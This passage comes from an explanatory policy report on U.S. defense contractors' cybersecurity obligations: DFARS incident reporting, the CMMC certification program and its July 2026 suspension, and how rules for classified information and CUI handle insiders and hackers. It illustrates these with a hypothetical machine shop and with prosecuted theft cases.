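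These officials need to know what has happened because they may have to change their plans. Kalka told Host that they might alter how they buy a system or conduct a mission if they learn that sensitive information about it has been lost. They also need to know if ransomware has left a munitions supplier unable to deliver. In the shop's case, the missile's program office would have to consider what an adversary could do with knowledge of the fin's shape and materials.

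The Defense Department tries to reassure companies that it won't hold a report against them. Under the 2016 rule, a report is not by itself evidence that a company had inadequate security, and a contracting officer must consult the department's cybersecurity staff before judging whether the company complied. A company might still hesitate to report, because the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) forwards the report to the officer who manages the company's contract, and the department may share information from it with law enforcement and counterintelligence investigators.

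DC3 issued 1,296 cyber threat reports and 170,503 indicators (technical clues such as the addresses hackers use) in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. These draw on information from volunteers, other agencies and public sources as well as the compulsory reports, so the totals don't show how much the compulsory reports contribute.

### How many reports arrive, and in what state

DC3's annual report does not give the number of incident reports DC3 received. In an older count, GAO found more than 1,500 mandatory reports from September 2015, when companies began filing them under the expanded clause, through the end of 2021, or roughly 240 a year. From 2015 through 2021, companies also sent 4,371 voluntary reports about activity that did not meet the threshold for a mandatory one.

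An earlier count was much lower. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that 126 contractors had reported 248 security incidents from March 2015 through June 2018. These included stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as hacking. If the two offices counted the same thing, companies must have filed reports nearly five times as fast after mid-2018 as before, but the offices may have counted differently.

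More recent figures are incomplete. Smithers' *Third Quarter 2025 DCISE Findings*, a certification company's summary of a DC3 report, puts ransomware in 5 percent of that quarter's mandatory reports and says that ransomware reporting rose 56 percent from the quarter before. The underlying counts are missing, so the rise could be from 9 reports to 14 or from 90 to 140. Kalka said in March 2026 that attacks were growing in number and sophistication, probably with help from AI, but the published figures are too sparse to show by how much.

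Many of the reports were also late or incomplete. From a sample of reports filed in 2015 through 2021, GAO estimated that companies sent 51 percent of them more than four days after discovering the incident, and 20 percent more than 20 days after. (GAO used four days because the records gave dates but not hours.) In 55 percent of reports, the company did not know whether the attack had succeeded, and in 21 percent it did not know whether the incident had affected covered defense information. These estimates have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points. Only about 11 percent of reports included a follow-up, so the department may never have learned the outcome of many incidents.

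DC3 officials told GAO that the wording of the clause was partly to blame. Some companies began counting time toward the reporting deadline only after an internal review had confirmed the incident, which could delay a report by weeks. After Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software, several defense companies found the code on their systems but did not report it, because they hadn't seen it run or take any data. On a plain reading of the clause, code that gives a foreign intelligence service a way into a system has a "potentially adverse effect," so these companies probably should have reported it.

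DC3 also cannot enforce the deadline; only the contracting officer can. DC3's officials generally cared more about getting complete information than about getting it fast. GAO recommended that the department find ways to encourage companies to report more fully and promptly. It has since closed the recommendation because the department began briefing companies on reporting in May 2023 and offers them free security services. Those steps may well have helped, but GAO cited no new figures on how late the reports are, and the clause still does not define "discovery."

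### The 2019 audit of contractors' networks

Incident reports reveal little about companies that never notice an intruder. Someone has to inspect the networks to find those intrusions, and the clause did not require anyone to do so. When companies asked how the department would verify their security, it answered in 2016 that the rule required no certification of any kind. A company agreed to comply by signing the contract.

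The Secretary of Defense later asked the inspector general to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI. Auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had defense contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because the contract had expired, the company had no contracts involving CUI, or it kept the CUI on government systems. That left nine, and the auditors added a tenth company to follow up on weaknesses they had found in an earlier audit.

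The auditors found failings at the nine companies. Some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, or did not enforce strong passwords. Some did not find or fix known weaknesses in their networks. Others left CUI unprotected on removable drives, gave people access without regard to their duties, or did not properly record security incidents. These are basic measures. A company that doesn't review activity on its systems or document its incidents will struggle to report an intruder within 72 hours.

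The auditors did not choose the 26 companies as a statistical sample, so nobody can estimate from the nine what share of all contractors had such problems. But other contractors probably had them too. Inside Defense reported that another inspector general audit, of contractors that conduct military research, also found companies failing to protect CUI.

The 2019 audit also found problems at the department itself. Its contracting offices had no process for checking a company's security before awarding a contract or for confirming afterward that the company had the minimum controls in place. They did not always know which contracts involved CUI, so the department did not know how much of its information contractors held. In one case, classified information ended up on a commercial cloud service and a webmail server. The responsible agency and a contractor failed to act promptly, and the information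 stayed there for almost two years.

The auditors also wanted the department to require that passwords have at least 15 characters and that systems lock after 15 minutes without use. The chief information officer's deputy refused, arguing that the government-wide rules on CUI did not allow the department to impose stricter requirements. The DoD Office of Inspector General later listed two of the audit's recommendations as open. The department went on to develop scoring and certification under CMMC to address the larger problem of verification.

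### What companies said about marking and cost

Companies had warned about the marking of CUI well before the audit. In comments on the 2015 versions, several said that they should not have to decide what was sensitive, and that the clause should cover only information the department had marked or expressly identified. In 2016, the department accepted a duty to identify the information it supplied, but companies remained responsible for recognizing protected information they created during the work.

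The audit largely supported this complaint. It found that contracting offices had no process for marking documents or for telling companies which category of CUI a contract involved. Companies that have to guess may leave sensitive data exposed or pay to protect data that doesn't need it. But poor marking can't explain all of the auditors' findings, such as weak passwords, which are a security risk even on a network with no CUI.

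Cost was the other main objection, especially for small firms. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which represents them within the government, warned that many would have to buy software and outside help, and that the expense could keep them out of defense work. It suggested a one-time subsidy or low-cost services from universities. Other commenters asked for an exemption or a separate standard for small businesses.

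The department turned all of this down. It said that it had no money for a subsidy and that a drawing stolen from a small company is worth as much to a thief as one stolen from a large company. It also argued that losing technology would cost the nation far more than protecting it, though it gave no figure for either. It admitted it did not know what compliance would cost. It put the number of affected small prime contractors at 12,000 but had no reliable estimate for subcontractors.

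The department said companies could include the expense in their prices. That helped companies with few competitors. But the machine shop might be bidding against shops that promised the same security and hadn't paid for it, and as long as nobody checked before the award, it could lose the work to a lower bid from one of them.

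## CMMC, from self-assessment to outside certification and suspension

The department created CMMC to verify security practices that companies had until then only promised to follow. For eight years after the 2017 deadline for meeting NIST SP 800-171, the government largely relied on companies to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. For most companies, CMMC adds no new security requirements but requires evidence that they meet the existing ones.

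### Six years of rulemaking

In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, Congress ordered the Defense Department to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) also links CMMC to the inspector general's 2019 audit of contractors' networks.

The department's interim rule, published on September 29, 2020, took effect on November 30. It launched CMMC and added a contract clause requiring companies with CUI to score themselves on a 110-point scale. *CMMC Level 2*, a guide by the law firm McDermott, explains that CMMC still uses that scale. From late 2020, the department therefore had a score for each company, though in most cases the company had supplied it.

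Outside certification was harder to arrange. The department did not have enough inspectors to visit every company, so in March 2020 it made an agreement with a new organization, now called The Cyber AB, to accredit private assessors. Companies complained that the framework was too complex and that outside assessments would cost too much. Small businesses, roughly three-quarters of the defense industry, complained most. In November 2021 the department announced a simpler version with fewer levels and without the practices it had added to the federal standards. The new version also let more companies assess themselves. The department suspended the pilot then under way.

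GAO also criticized the early program because the department had no way to measure outcomes, such as whether CMMC reduced the risk to sensitive information. GAO has since recorded that the department acted on its recommendation to develop such measures, but there has been little to measure because the department froze the rollout when it had barely begun.

The simpler version needed two regulations. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), published on October 15 of that year, established the levels, assessments and scoring. Contracting officers could not make CMMC a general condition of award until a second rule added it to the contracting regulations. The Federal Register (2025) published that rule on September 10, and it took effect on November 10, almost six years after Congress asked for a framework.

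The department planned to bring in the requirements over three years.

| Phase | Planned start | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| I | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments |
| II | November 10, 2026 | Outside assessments for many companies with CUI |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessments for the most sensitive programs |
| IV | November 2028 | CMMC in all covered solicitations, contracts and option periods |

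Only the first phase has begun.

### Three levels and who checks them

CMMC has three levels, and Level 2 comes in two forms. The purchasing office decides which level a contract needs based on how sensitive the information is.

| Status | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | FCI | 15 | The company | Every year |
| Level 2 (Self) | Some CUI | 110 | The company | Every three years |
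| Level 2 (C3PAO) | Defense-related CUI | 110 | An accredited private organization | Every three years |
| Level 3 | CUI for critical programs | 134 | The government | Every three years |

The machine shop's fin drawing is defense-related CUI, so under the full program the shop would need an outside assessment. It would hire a C3PAO, a private organization that The Cyber AB has accredited or authorized. The assessors would read the shop's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its security measures. A C3PAO must itself pass a Level 2 assessment by the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, the government team that also assesses companies for Level 3. Companies choose and pay their own assessors, which is an obvious weakness, though the same is true of financial auditing. The Cyber AB can hear appeals when a company disputes a result.

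Self-assessors are supposed to follow the same procedure as outside assessors. The shop's owner would go through the same 110 requirements, look at the same evidence and enter the result in the Supplier Performance Risk System, the department's database. But unlike an outside assessor, the owner could lose a contract if the result is poor.

Level 3 adds 24 requirements to the 110 in Level 2. The department chose them from the 35 in a companion standard, NIST SP 800-172, which is meant to protect against skilled, persistent hackers such as those who work for governments. A company can't begin a Level 3 assessment until it has a perfect score at Level 2.

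At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. If a company with a Level 2 self-assessment misses an affirmation, the assessment lapses, according to the Department of War. Nothing else in the program obliges a company to recheck its compliance between one three-year assessment and the next. The affirmation also identifies a person who vouched for the company, which matters if the claim turns out to be false.

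### How a company gets its score

Under the regulation's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* (eCFR), a company starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much harm the gap could do. It loses five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if the effect would be limited or indirect.

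The regulation lists 42 requirements worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. Two others are worth five or three points, depending on how far the company falls short. A company loses five points if nobody uses multifactor authentication, but three if only administrators and people who log in remotely use it. It loses five points if it doesn't encrypt CUI at all, and three if its encryption hasn't passed the government's testing, known as FIPS validation. The remaining requirement, a written security plan describing the company's systems, has no point value because the assessment can't go ahead without an up-to-date plan.

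The scale therefore runs well below zero:

110 − (42 × 5) − (14 × 3) − (51 × 1) − (2 × 5) = −203

A company with only a plan would score −203. Apart from the two variable cases, companies get no partial credit. A requirement is met only if the company satisfies every part of it and can show final documents, not drafts. However, an assessor also counts a requirement as met if it doesn't apply to the company, or if the company has properly recorded a temporary fault and can show progress in fixing it.

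A company that scores below 110 may still get a conditional status, which lets it win a contract while it finishes the work. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, requires the company to earn at least 80 percent of the points, or 88. The company may defer only gaps worth one point, with an exception for encryption that lacks FIPS validation. It can never defer six requirements: control of connections to outside systems, control of what the company posts publicly, the security plan, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of keys and other access devices. All of these except the security plan are also among the 15 basic requirements of Level 1, where companies can't defer anything.

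Suppose the machine shop finds four gaps.

| Gap | Requirement | Points lost | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server allows unlimited password guesses | 3.1.8 | 1 | Yes |
| The shop encrypts CUI with software that lacks FIPS validation | 3.13.11 | 3 | Yes, under the exception |
| Only administrators and remote users have multifactor authentication | 3.5.3 | 3 | No, because it costs more than one point |
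| Nobody keeps a record of who enters the building | 3.10.4 | 1 | No, because it is one of the six |

The shop has lost eight points, so its score is 102, or about 93 percent. That is far above the pass mark, but the shop doesn't get even a conditional status, because it must close two of its gaps before the assessment ends. If it does so by extending multifactor authentication to everybody and starting to keep an entry log, its score rises to 106 and it gets the conditional status. It then has 180 days to limit password guesses and replace the encryption software. If it finishes in time, it gets a final status, which lasts three years from the date of the conditional one; otherwise, the conditional status expires.

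Under these conditions, a company with 22 deferrable one-point gaps scores 88 and may bid, while a company that lacks only protection against malicious software scores 105 and may not. This ranking is odd, but it seems right to me for security, since one serious gap can matter more than 22 minor ones.

### Too few assessors

For Phase II to work, thousands of companies would have to find a C3PAO with time to assess them. In December 2025 there were 92 C3PAOs, and GAO counted another 28 on the way, half of them still waiting for their own government assessment. Of the 633 certified assessors, 290 had the experience to lead a team. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that the number of C3PAOs had reached only about 100 by May 2026, and that experts said the Pentagon needed thousands.

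GAO puts the defense industry at about 200,000 companies, fewer than the 337,968 in the department's contract rule. If one in ten of those 200,000 needed an outside assessment every three years, the 92 organizations would have to complete about 6,700 assessments a year. That is about 72 each, or more than one a week. The one-in-ten share is only an assumption, but the true share would have to be much lower for the work to look easy.

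The department's own staff weren't ready either. Program officials wanted 70 percent of the relevant acquisition workforce, about 113,000 people, to take an introductory CMMC course within a year of the program's start. By September 2025, two months before the start, 267 people had completed it.

Officials told GAO that if shortages became serious, senior acquisition leaders could waive the assessment requirement. GAO objected that waivers would leave the shortage in place and that frequent use would defeat the program's purpose. Under a January 2025 memo, waivers were also not appropriate for work that cleared contractors had to perform, which connects the two sets of rules. In March 2026, GAO recommended that the department document such outside risks and plan for them. The department agreed, and four months later it stopped the rollout.

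### The suspension of July 2026

On July 13, 2026, the department suspended Phase II and the milestones after it. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, wrote in a memo that CMMC was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry quickly, according to *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026).

Some program offices had begun requiring outside assessments months before they had to. The department told contracting officers to remove those requirements. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026), the officers had to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable, and existing contracts before the next option or at the next scheduled administrative change. The instruction covered government assessments for Level 3 as well as private ones for Level 2.

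The department adopted a list of ten basic standards for office and industrial computer systems as a practical benchmark for the remaining self-assessments and government spot checks, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026). The machine shop's score once again rests on its own assessment. If the shop had already paid a C3PAO, it would now be bidding against shops that hadn't.

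A CMMC Reform Task Force had 60 days to review the program, so its report was due in mid-September. The department also asked companies to say by August 14 which of the 110 requirements reduce risk. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy, it asked about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities" as well, which suggests that officials were already considering a larger permanent role for self-assessment.

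On September 9, Davies said that more than 1,100 responses had arrived, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that people, not AI, were reading them. More than half supported the hold and some level of reform, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). That majority is less informative than it sounds because it combines support for a pause with support for reform, so it could include companies that want outside assessments to continue in a cheaper form. The responses may also overrepresent the companies with the largest bills, since they had the most reason to write in.

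### Davies and Arrington

One of Davies's two main arguments was that high costs, too few assessors and complicated timelines were driving small and new companies out of defense work, MeriTalk reported. The department's own estimate puts the cost at about $4 billion a year, and the figures on assessors support her point about the shortage. CSIS adds that some large contractors were demanding Level 2 from small suppliers that had no CUI, in case the contractors needed to share some with them later. Those suppliers faced 110 requirements instead of the 15 the rules required.

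The burden argument is weaker where it conflates the cost of an assessment with the cost of security. A company that installs encryption to pass an assessment is paying for something its contract already required. The freeze removes the assessor's fee and the work of preparing for the visit, but the contract still requires the encryption.

Davies also argued that CMMC measures the wrong thing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, because an assessment captures one moment while security has to keep pace with the threat. She pointed out that CMMC protects data but does little to keep a production line running. Ransomware that stopped the machine shop's milling machines could delay the missile without exposing any drawings.

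Both points are fair, but neither is a reason to prefer self-assessment. A self-assessment every three years is also a snapshot, and it covers the same requirements. Continuous monitoring would answer the objection, but the department has not yet put it in place, and the freeze has removed the more independent of the two assessments.

Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, argued in August that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard, and she favored improving the program (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). The freeze loosened the checking, but the standard's 110 requirements still apply. It is also hard to establish that CMMC works, because the department stopped the rollout before outside certification became a general requirement. Nobody has published a comparison of data losses at certified and uncertified companies.

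The assessors, who have a stake in the outcome, asked Davies how the department would now prove that contractors follow federal policy. The question is a good one despite that stake, and she conceded that it was still unresolved. The Cyber AB, whose business depends on assessments continuing, defended private, market-based assessment as the opposite of bureaucracy, but supported cutting duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations.

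### Whether companies score themselves honestly

The dispute depends heavily on how accurate self-assessments are. If companies score themselves correctly, outside assessors add little besides expense. The best test would be to have government assessors score a random sample of companies and compare the results with the companies' own scores, but the available evidence is weaker than that.

Audits are the most direct evidence. According to CSIS, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022, three years after the audit of contractors' networks, and found that all ten violated the NIST standard. But both samples are very small, and a violation may be anything from one missing log to an open network, so the results can't show how inaccurate a typical score is.

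The government has also reassessed companies itself, through a team at the Defense Contract Management Agency. The agency had assessed 357 entities by the time of the 2024 program rule, according to *CFR 32 Digest* (2024), a summary by the cybersecurity company Coalfire Federal. That is about one in 560 of GAO's 200,000 companies. Many of those companies hold no CUI and would never need an assessment, so a company like the machine shop was more likely than that to be assessed, but an owner who inflated the score could still reasonably expect to go undetected for years.

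Some contractors that misstate their security face lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. An employee who knows about the fraud can bring the case and keep part of the money. MORSE Corp, a defense contractor, settled for $4.6 million and the Georgia Tech Research Corporation for $875,000, according to *Update on the CMMC Pause* by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services. These companies could be liable for false statements about their security even if hackers had stolen nothing.

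Ramish and Prince argue that the freeze may increase this legal risk, since a company's own statements now face more scrutiny. The threat of a lawsuit probably makes some officials more careful about what they sign, but it works slowly and depends on somebody inside the company speaking up. In a company with a dozen employees, the only person who understands the score may be the one who entered it. Settlements also can't show how common false scores are, because they come from cases that somebody chose to pursue.

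The responses to the department's request are a less direct clue. Internal summaries covered 997 of them, including 509 from the defense industry. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, drawing on Federal News Network reporting, says respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over what they had to protect, and some also complained about assessors' fees. Much of this is the cost of meeting requirements that have applied since 2017. Licenses need renewing, so a complaint about their price doesn't prove that a company lacked them before. But if many companies are only now facing the cost of basic measures, some must have reported better security than they had.

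All of this evidence suggests that the scores are too high, but not by how much. It is enough to justify some independent checking. It doesn't settle whether every company with defense-related CUI needs a visit every three years, or whether unannounced government checks on a random sample would deter inflated scores for less money.

### What the task force outlined in October

The task force's options, which Federal News Network reported on October 27, address confusion more than dishonesty. Its short-term suggestions were more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. Better marking might help the most. If the missile company and the program office told the machine shop exactly which drawings were CUI, the shop could keep them on one well-protected computer and leave the rest of its network out of the assessment.

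Other changes would take longer. The department could give companies credit for work they had already done under other security frameworks and change the deadlines for closing gaps. The task force also discussed restarting Phase II in a narrower form. As of October 30, according to Hive Systems, the department had neither approved these options and recommendations nor set a new date for Phase II.

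The task force also raised the possibility of moving from Revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171 to Revision 3, which NIST issued in May 2024. The change would answer the complaint that CMMC relies on an outdated standard, but it could delay any return to outside certification. Officials who oversee the accreditation and training of assessors told GAO that once the department finished new rules, they might need up to a year to update their courses and exams.

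## Where the two sets of rules overlap and what neither covers

An insider or a network intruder could steal either classified information or CUI. That gives four combinations, each with its own rules.

| | Insider | Network intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Rule: the NISPOM's insider threat program. Inspector: DCSA. Reports: adverse information about cleared employees, suspicious contacts and losses go to DCSA; possible espionage goes to the FBI. | Rule: the NISPOM's requirements for classified systems. Inspector: DCSA, which also authorizes each system. Reports: any cyber incident goes to DCSA immediately. |
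| CUI | Rule: a few requirements in NIST SP 800-171. Inspector: mostly the company itself. Reports: only what counts as a cyber incident, within 72 hours. | Rule: the DFARS clause and NIST SP 800-171. Inspector: mostly the company itself, with some government checks. Reports: any cyber incident, within 72 hours. |

The Department of Defense deliberately kept the two sets of rules separate. *Subpart 204.73*, the part of its contracting rules that governs the DFARS clause, leaves the requirements for classified information unchanged. In the NISPOM, eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* places compliance with the CUI rules outside the program. DCSA's inspectors may still check how a cleared company protects CUI, but only if the CUI belongs to a classified contract and DCSA has given the company its criteria. The machine shop receives only the fin drawing, so DCSA doesn't inspect it.

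### Hackers and classified systems

Change 2, best known for its insider threat requirement, also rewrote Chapter 8 of the NISPOM, on computers that hold classified information. Hanlon (2016), in *DSS Revises Cybersecurity Requirements for Contractors Handling Classified Information*, explained the new procedure to clients of the law firm Holland & Knight. The government authorized a system for three years and had to review any change to its hardware, software or connections. To ease the workload, the Defense Security Service could also grant 180-day interim authorizations, renewable for another 180 days.

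The rules are now in section 117.18 of the regulation. If the missile company wants a new server for its radar data, it first rates the harm a failure would do. Unless the contract sets other levels, the starting point in the eCFR is moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability, so theft is a bigger concern than tampering or downtime. The company then chooses its security controls, installs and tests them, and certifies to DCSA that they work. It can't load any radar data until DCSA agrees. The machine shop could buy a server and put the fin drawing on it the same day without anyone's permission.

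The rules for classified systems also deal with insiders. The missile company must monitor what users do on its classified network, and the manager in charge of the system must coordinate with the official who runs the insider threat program. DCSA (2020) built the insider threat standards into its manual for authorizing these systems. But the regulation allows the monitoring to be "either automated or manual," so a small company might just have an administrator read through the logs every Friday, while agencies must be able to log keystrokes.

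If a hacker reaches the radar server, the company must tell DCSA immediately. According to eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements*, the report must describe the hacker's method and the information at risk, and include a sample of any malware the company has isolated. The company must also find out whether it has lost classified information. If it has, it must send an initial report and later a final one, which names whoever was primarily responsible and explains what the company has done to prevent a repeat.

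The same hacker may well have been on the company's unclassified network too, which would require a separate report under the DFARS clause. The Department of Defense (2016) wanted a single reporting mechanism for incidents on unclassified networks, but it left companies' other reporting duties in place. If the company suspects espionage, it must also send a written report to the FBI. One break-in could therefore produce reports to three offices, each of which would start with different information about it.

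### What the CUI standard does about insiders

NIST SP 800-171 is mainly a network security standard, but several of its 110 requirements would also hinder a dishonest employee. The comparison below sets the six most relevant requirements against the rules for classified work, using the short titles from the Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide* for Level 2.

| Short title | What a company with CUI must do | What happens beyond that for classified work |
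|---|---|---|
| "Insider Threat Awareness" | Train managers and employees to recognize and report warning signs | The company passes relevant signs to the government |
| "Screen Individuals" | Screen people, by a method it chooses, before they get access | The government investigates each person and decides who gets a clearance |
| "Least Privilege" and "Separation of Duties" | Limit access to what a job requires, and split sensitive tasks between people | The company admits only cleared people with a need to know |
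| "System Auditing" | Keep logs that would support an investigation | The company monitors users and combines the results with other records |
| "Personnel Actions" | End people's access when they leave or change jobs | The company tells DCSA when a cleared employee leaves |

The limits on access are the strongest of these measures. In one of the guide's examples, an administrator creates an account for a new employee but cannot give it access to CUI. A second administrator does that after hearing from the program manager, so a dishonest administrator would need an accomplice. This protects CUI even if nobody has noticed anything odd about the person, and it also works against hackers.

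The other measures are weaker. The guide gives criminal and credit checks as an example of screening, but a company only has to define its own screening and carry it out, so a less thorough check could also pass. The guide also allows a company that can log every file opening to turn that logging on only in specific circumstances, because it can slow the system down. The shop might then have no record of who opened the fin drawing last month.

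Training comes closest to what an insider threat program does. The guide describes a coworker reporting an employee who normally leaves at five but has started staying until nine, with no project to explain it. In a cleared company, the report should reach someone who can check it against the print logs and the personnel file. A company that has only CUI must have a way to receive the report but does not have to check it against anything.

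Level 3 of CMMC includes a requirement, titled "Adverse Information," that would partly fix this. If a company learns something that casts doubt on a person with access to CUI, it must protect its systems while it investigates. In the example in the Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide* for Level 3, an employee is convicted of shoplifting, and the company starts watching the employee's computer use more closely. But the suspension of CMMC's later phases has stopped the rollout of Level 3.

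### When an uncleared employee takes a drawing

The two sets of rules protect least against an employee without a clearance who takes CUI. Suppose a court orders the shop to withhold part of a machinist's wages, as another court did with the missile company's engineer. The missile company might report the engineer's debts to DCSA, but the machinist's would stay in the shop's payroll file. The government has never investigated the machinist and isn't running automatic checks on criminal or financial records, and the shop has no team whose job is to ask why an employee with money trouble is copying drawings.

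Whether the shop must report the theft depends partly on how the machinist steals the drawing, because a cyber incident has to involve "the use of computer networks," according to the definition quoted in Mondaq's *Achieving Cyber Fitness in 2017*. Emailing the drawing counts. Copying it from a shared server to a personal drive probably does too, since the clause treats copying to unauthorized media as a compromise. But if the machinist photographs a paper copy, no network is involved, and the clause's duty to report doesn't seem to apply, even though the buyer gets the same drawing.

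The rules only partly cover uncleared employees at cleared companies. The missile company has an insider threat team, but it has to send adverse information to DCSA only about employees who are eligible for access to classified information. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) likewise requires only cleared staff to report foreign travel. The company must tell the FBI about possible espionage at any of its locations, whoever is involved, but that duty applies only once it suspects a crime. The company can choose to extend its program to everyone, and a sensible company might.

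The case of engineer Chenguang Gong shows how quickly unclassified technical data can leave a company. A research and development company near Los Angeles hired Gong in January 2023 to manage the design of circuits for infrared sensors, according to the Department of Justice's *Engineer Pleads Guilty to Stealing Trade Secret Technology*. Between about March 30 and April 26, when the company ended Gong's employment, Gong copied thousands of files from a work laptop to three personal storage devices. Gong made more than 1,800 of the transfers after accepting a job at one of the company's main competitors.

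The total was over 3,600 files, or nearly 130 a day. They included blueprints for sensors that detect missile launches from space. KION reported that many had labels such as "For Official Use Only" and "Export Controlled," which are used for sensitive unclassified material. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of theft of trade secrets and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, fined $100,000 and ordered to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

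The "Personnel Actions" requirement is a poor defense against this kind of theft because it takes effect when somebody leaves, and Gong copied files while still employed. An alert for bulk copying to removable drives would have had a better chance of catching him. His use of a laptop and plug-in storage also suggests that the most useful controls need not involve looking into anyone's debts or travel, since a company can block unapproved drives for everybody.

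Export-control law fills some of the gap. It forbids sending certain military technical data to a foreign person without a license, and it counts a handover inside the United States as an export. It applies to uncleared employees, and it doesn't require the data to be classified. Wei Sun, an engineer at Raytheon, took a company laptop containing data on an advanced missile guidance system on a personal trip to China in December 2018. The data was unclassified, but the government prosecuted Sun under export-control law, as the Department of Justice's *Former Raytheon Engineer Sentenced for Exporting Sensitive Military Related Technology to China* describes. (Sun held a secret clearance, so government vetting hadn't prevented it.)

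But export-control law works mainly by threatening punishment. It may persuade an engineer to leave the laptop at home, and it gives prosecutors something to charge, but it doesn't require the machine shop to watch for signs that someone is about to break the law. It also doesn't cover all CUI, and an employee who takes files to an American competitor hasn't exported anything, so prosecutors have to use trade-secret law or another statute. They can also bring export and trade-secret charges together. Yu Long, who took military program documents from United Technologies to China, pleaded guilty to an export offense and a trade-secret conspiracy, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Admits to Stealing Sensitive Military Program Documents From United Technologies*.

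### Stolen passwords and false identities

Some thieves are hard to place in either column of the table. If a hacker logs in to the missile company's unclassified network with an engineer's password, the first clue will probably be technical, such as a login from an unfamiliar address or while the engineer is asleep, so the network team should see it before the insider threat team does. But the network team may not be able to tell whether the engineer is traveling, is moonlighting or has had the password stolen. The insider threat team can settle that in minutes because it has access to badge and leave records. If the two teams don't talk, the company may spend its first day investigating an innocent engineer while the hacker carries on.

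Companies usually keep classified systems off the public internet, so a stolen password alone is unlikely to give anyone access to the radar data. The fin drawing is more exposed, and its protection at the shop depends on multifactor authentication and on whether somebody reads the logs.

North Korean remote workers have used stolen or borrowed identities to get computing jobs at American companies. Often a helper in the United States keeps the company's laptop at home and lets the worker operate it from abroad. The company itself creates the account and hands over the password, so on its network the worker looks like any other employee.

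A clearance investigation would be a serious obstacle to such a worker because it examines a person's past in far more depth than an ordinary hiring check. The screening in NIST SP 800-171 is a much smaller obstacle. If the shop runs a criminal check on a stolen identity, it learns only that the real owner of the name has no record. The shop's best chance of detecting the fraud before hiring is to meet the applicant and compare their face with their documents, which the standard doesn't specifically require.

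After hiring, the signs are spread across departments. Personnel staff may notice that the new employee avoids video calls, payroll may see that the bank details keep changing, and the network administrator may find that someone has installed remote-control software on the laptop. The software is probably the most likely to set off an alarm, so a cyber program would tend to detect the worker first. An insider threat program would be better at working out what the alarm meant, but the companies most exposed to this kind of fraud, those that hire uncleared people to work remotely, are the least likely to have such a program.

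### Whether the rules should stay separate

There are good reasons for the division. The government decides who may see classified information, so it can make investigation and monitoring a condition of access, but the machinist has not agreed to either. American employers can generally monitor their own networks if they tell their staff, so the harder privacy question is whether a shop owner should collect facts about an employee's debts, health and foreign relatives to protect a drawing of a fin.

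Companies also take a legal risk when they report someone. The NISPOM cites a 1967 appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*, under which a contractor may not be liable for defamation for reports the government requires. A shop that volunteers its suspicions about a machinist can't count on that protection.

DCSA already falls well short of its required inspections, and it would need far more staff to supervise insider threat programs at even a tenth of the companies in the CMMC estimate.

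One argument for merging the two sets of rules is that a foreign buyer doesn't care which office wrote them and will go to whichever company is easiest to steal from. The government has also merged security rules before, when it created the National Industrial Security Program. Until then, about 21 agencies had set their own requirements for contractors with classified information. Two agencies might require different safes for the same kind of document, which was expensive for everyone.

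Companies that already follow both sets of rules could save some work by combining them. FISWG's *CMMC and the Insider Threat* (2021), written for industrial security staff, argued that an insider threat program meeting the NISPOM's standards could address a large portion of the 171 practices in the first version of CMMC. That seems optimistic, since many of the practices concern things like encryption and software flaws, which insider threat teams have little to do with. The claim is more plausible for training, access and logs. Combining the rules also doesn't help the machine shop, which has no insider threat program to build on.

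The arguments for division are strongest as reasons not to extend clearances, government investigations and DCSA visits to everyone with CUI. They are much weaker as reasons not to ask each company with CUI to name one person who hears from payroll, supervisors and the network administrator. Small cleared firms already have such a person. The department could start from the "Adverse Information" requirement and apply it at Level 2, but it would need to limit what counts as adverse. Otherwise, a nervous owner might cut off any machinist who falls behind on a car loan.

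## What each set of rules costs

There is no official figure for what cleared contractors spend on insider threat programs or for what companies spend to meet the 110 requirements for CUI. The government has published a survey of cleared companies' total security costs, which ended after 2017, and the cost estimates that accompany its regulations. These measure such different things that comparing them is badly misleading.

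### Security costs at cleared companies

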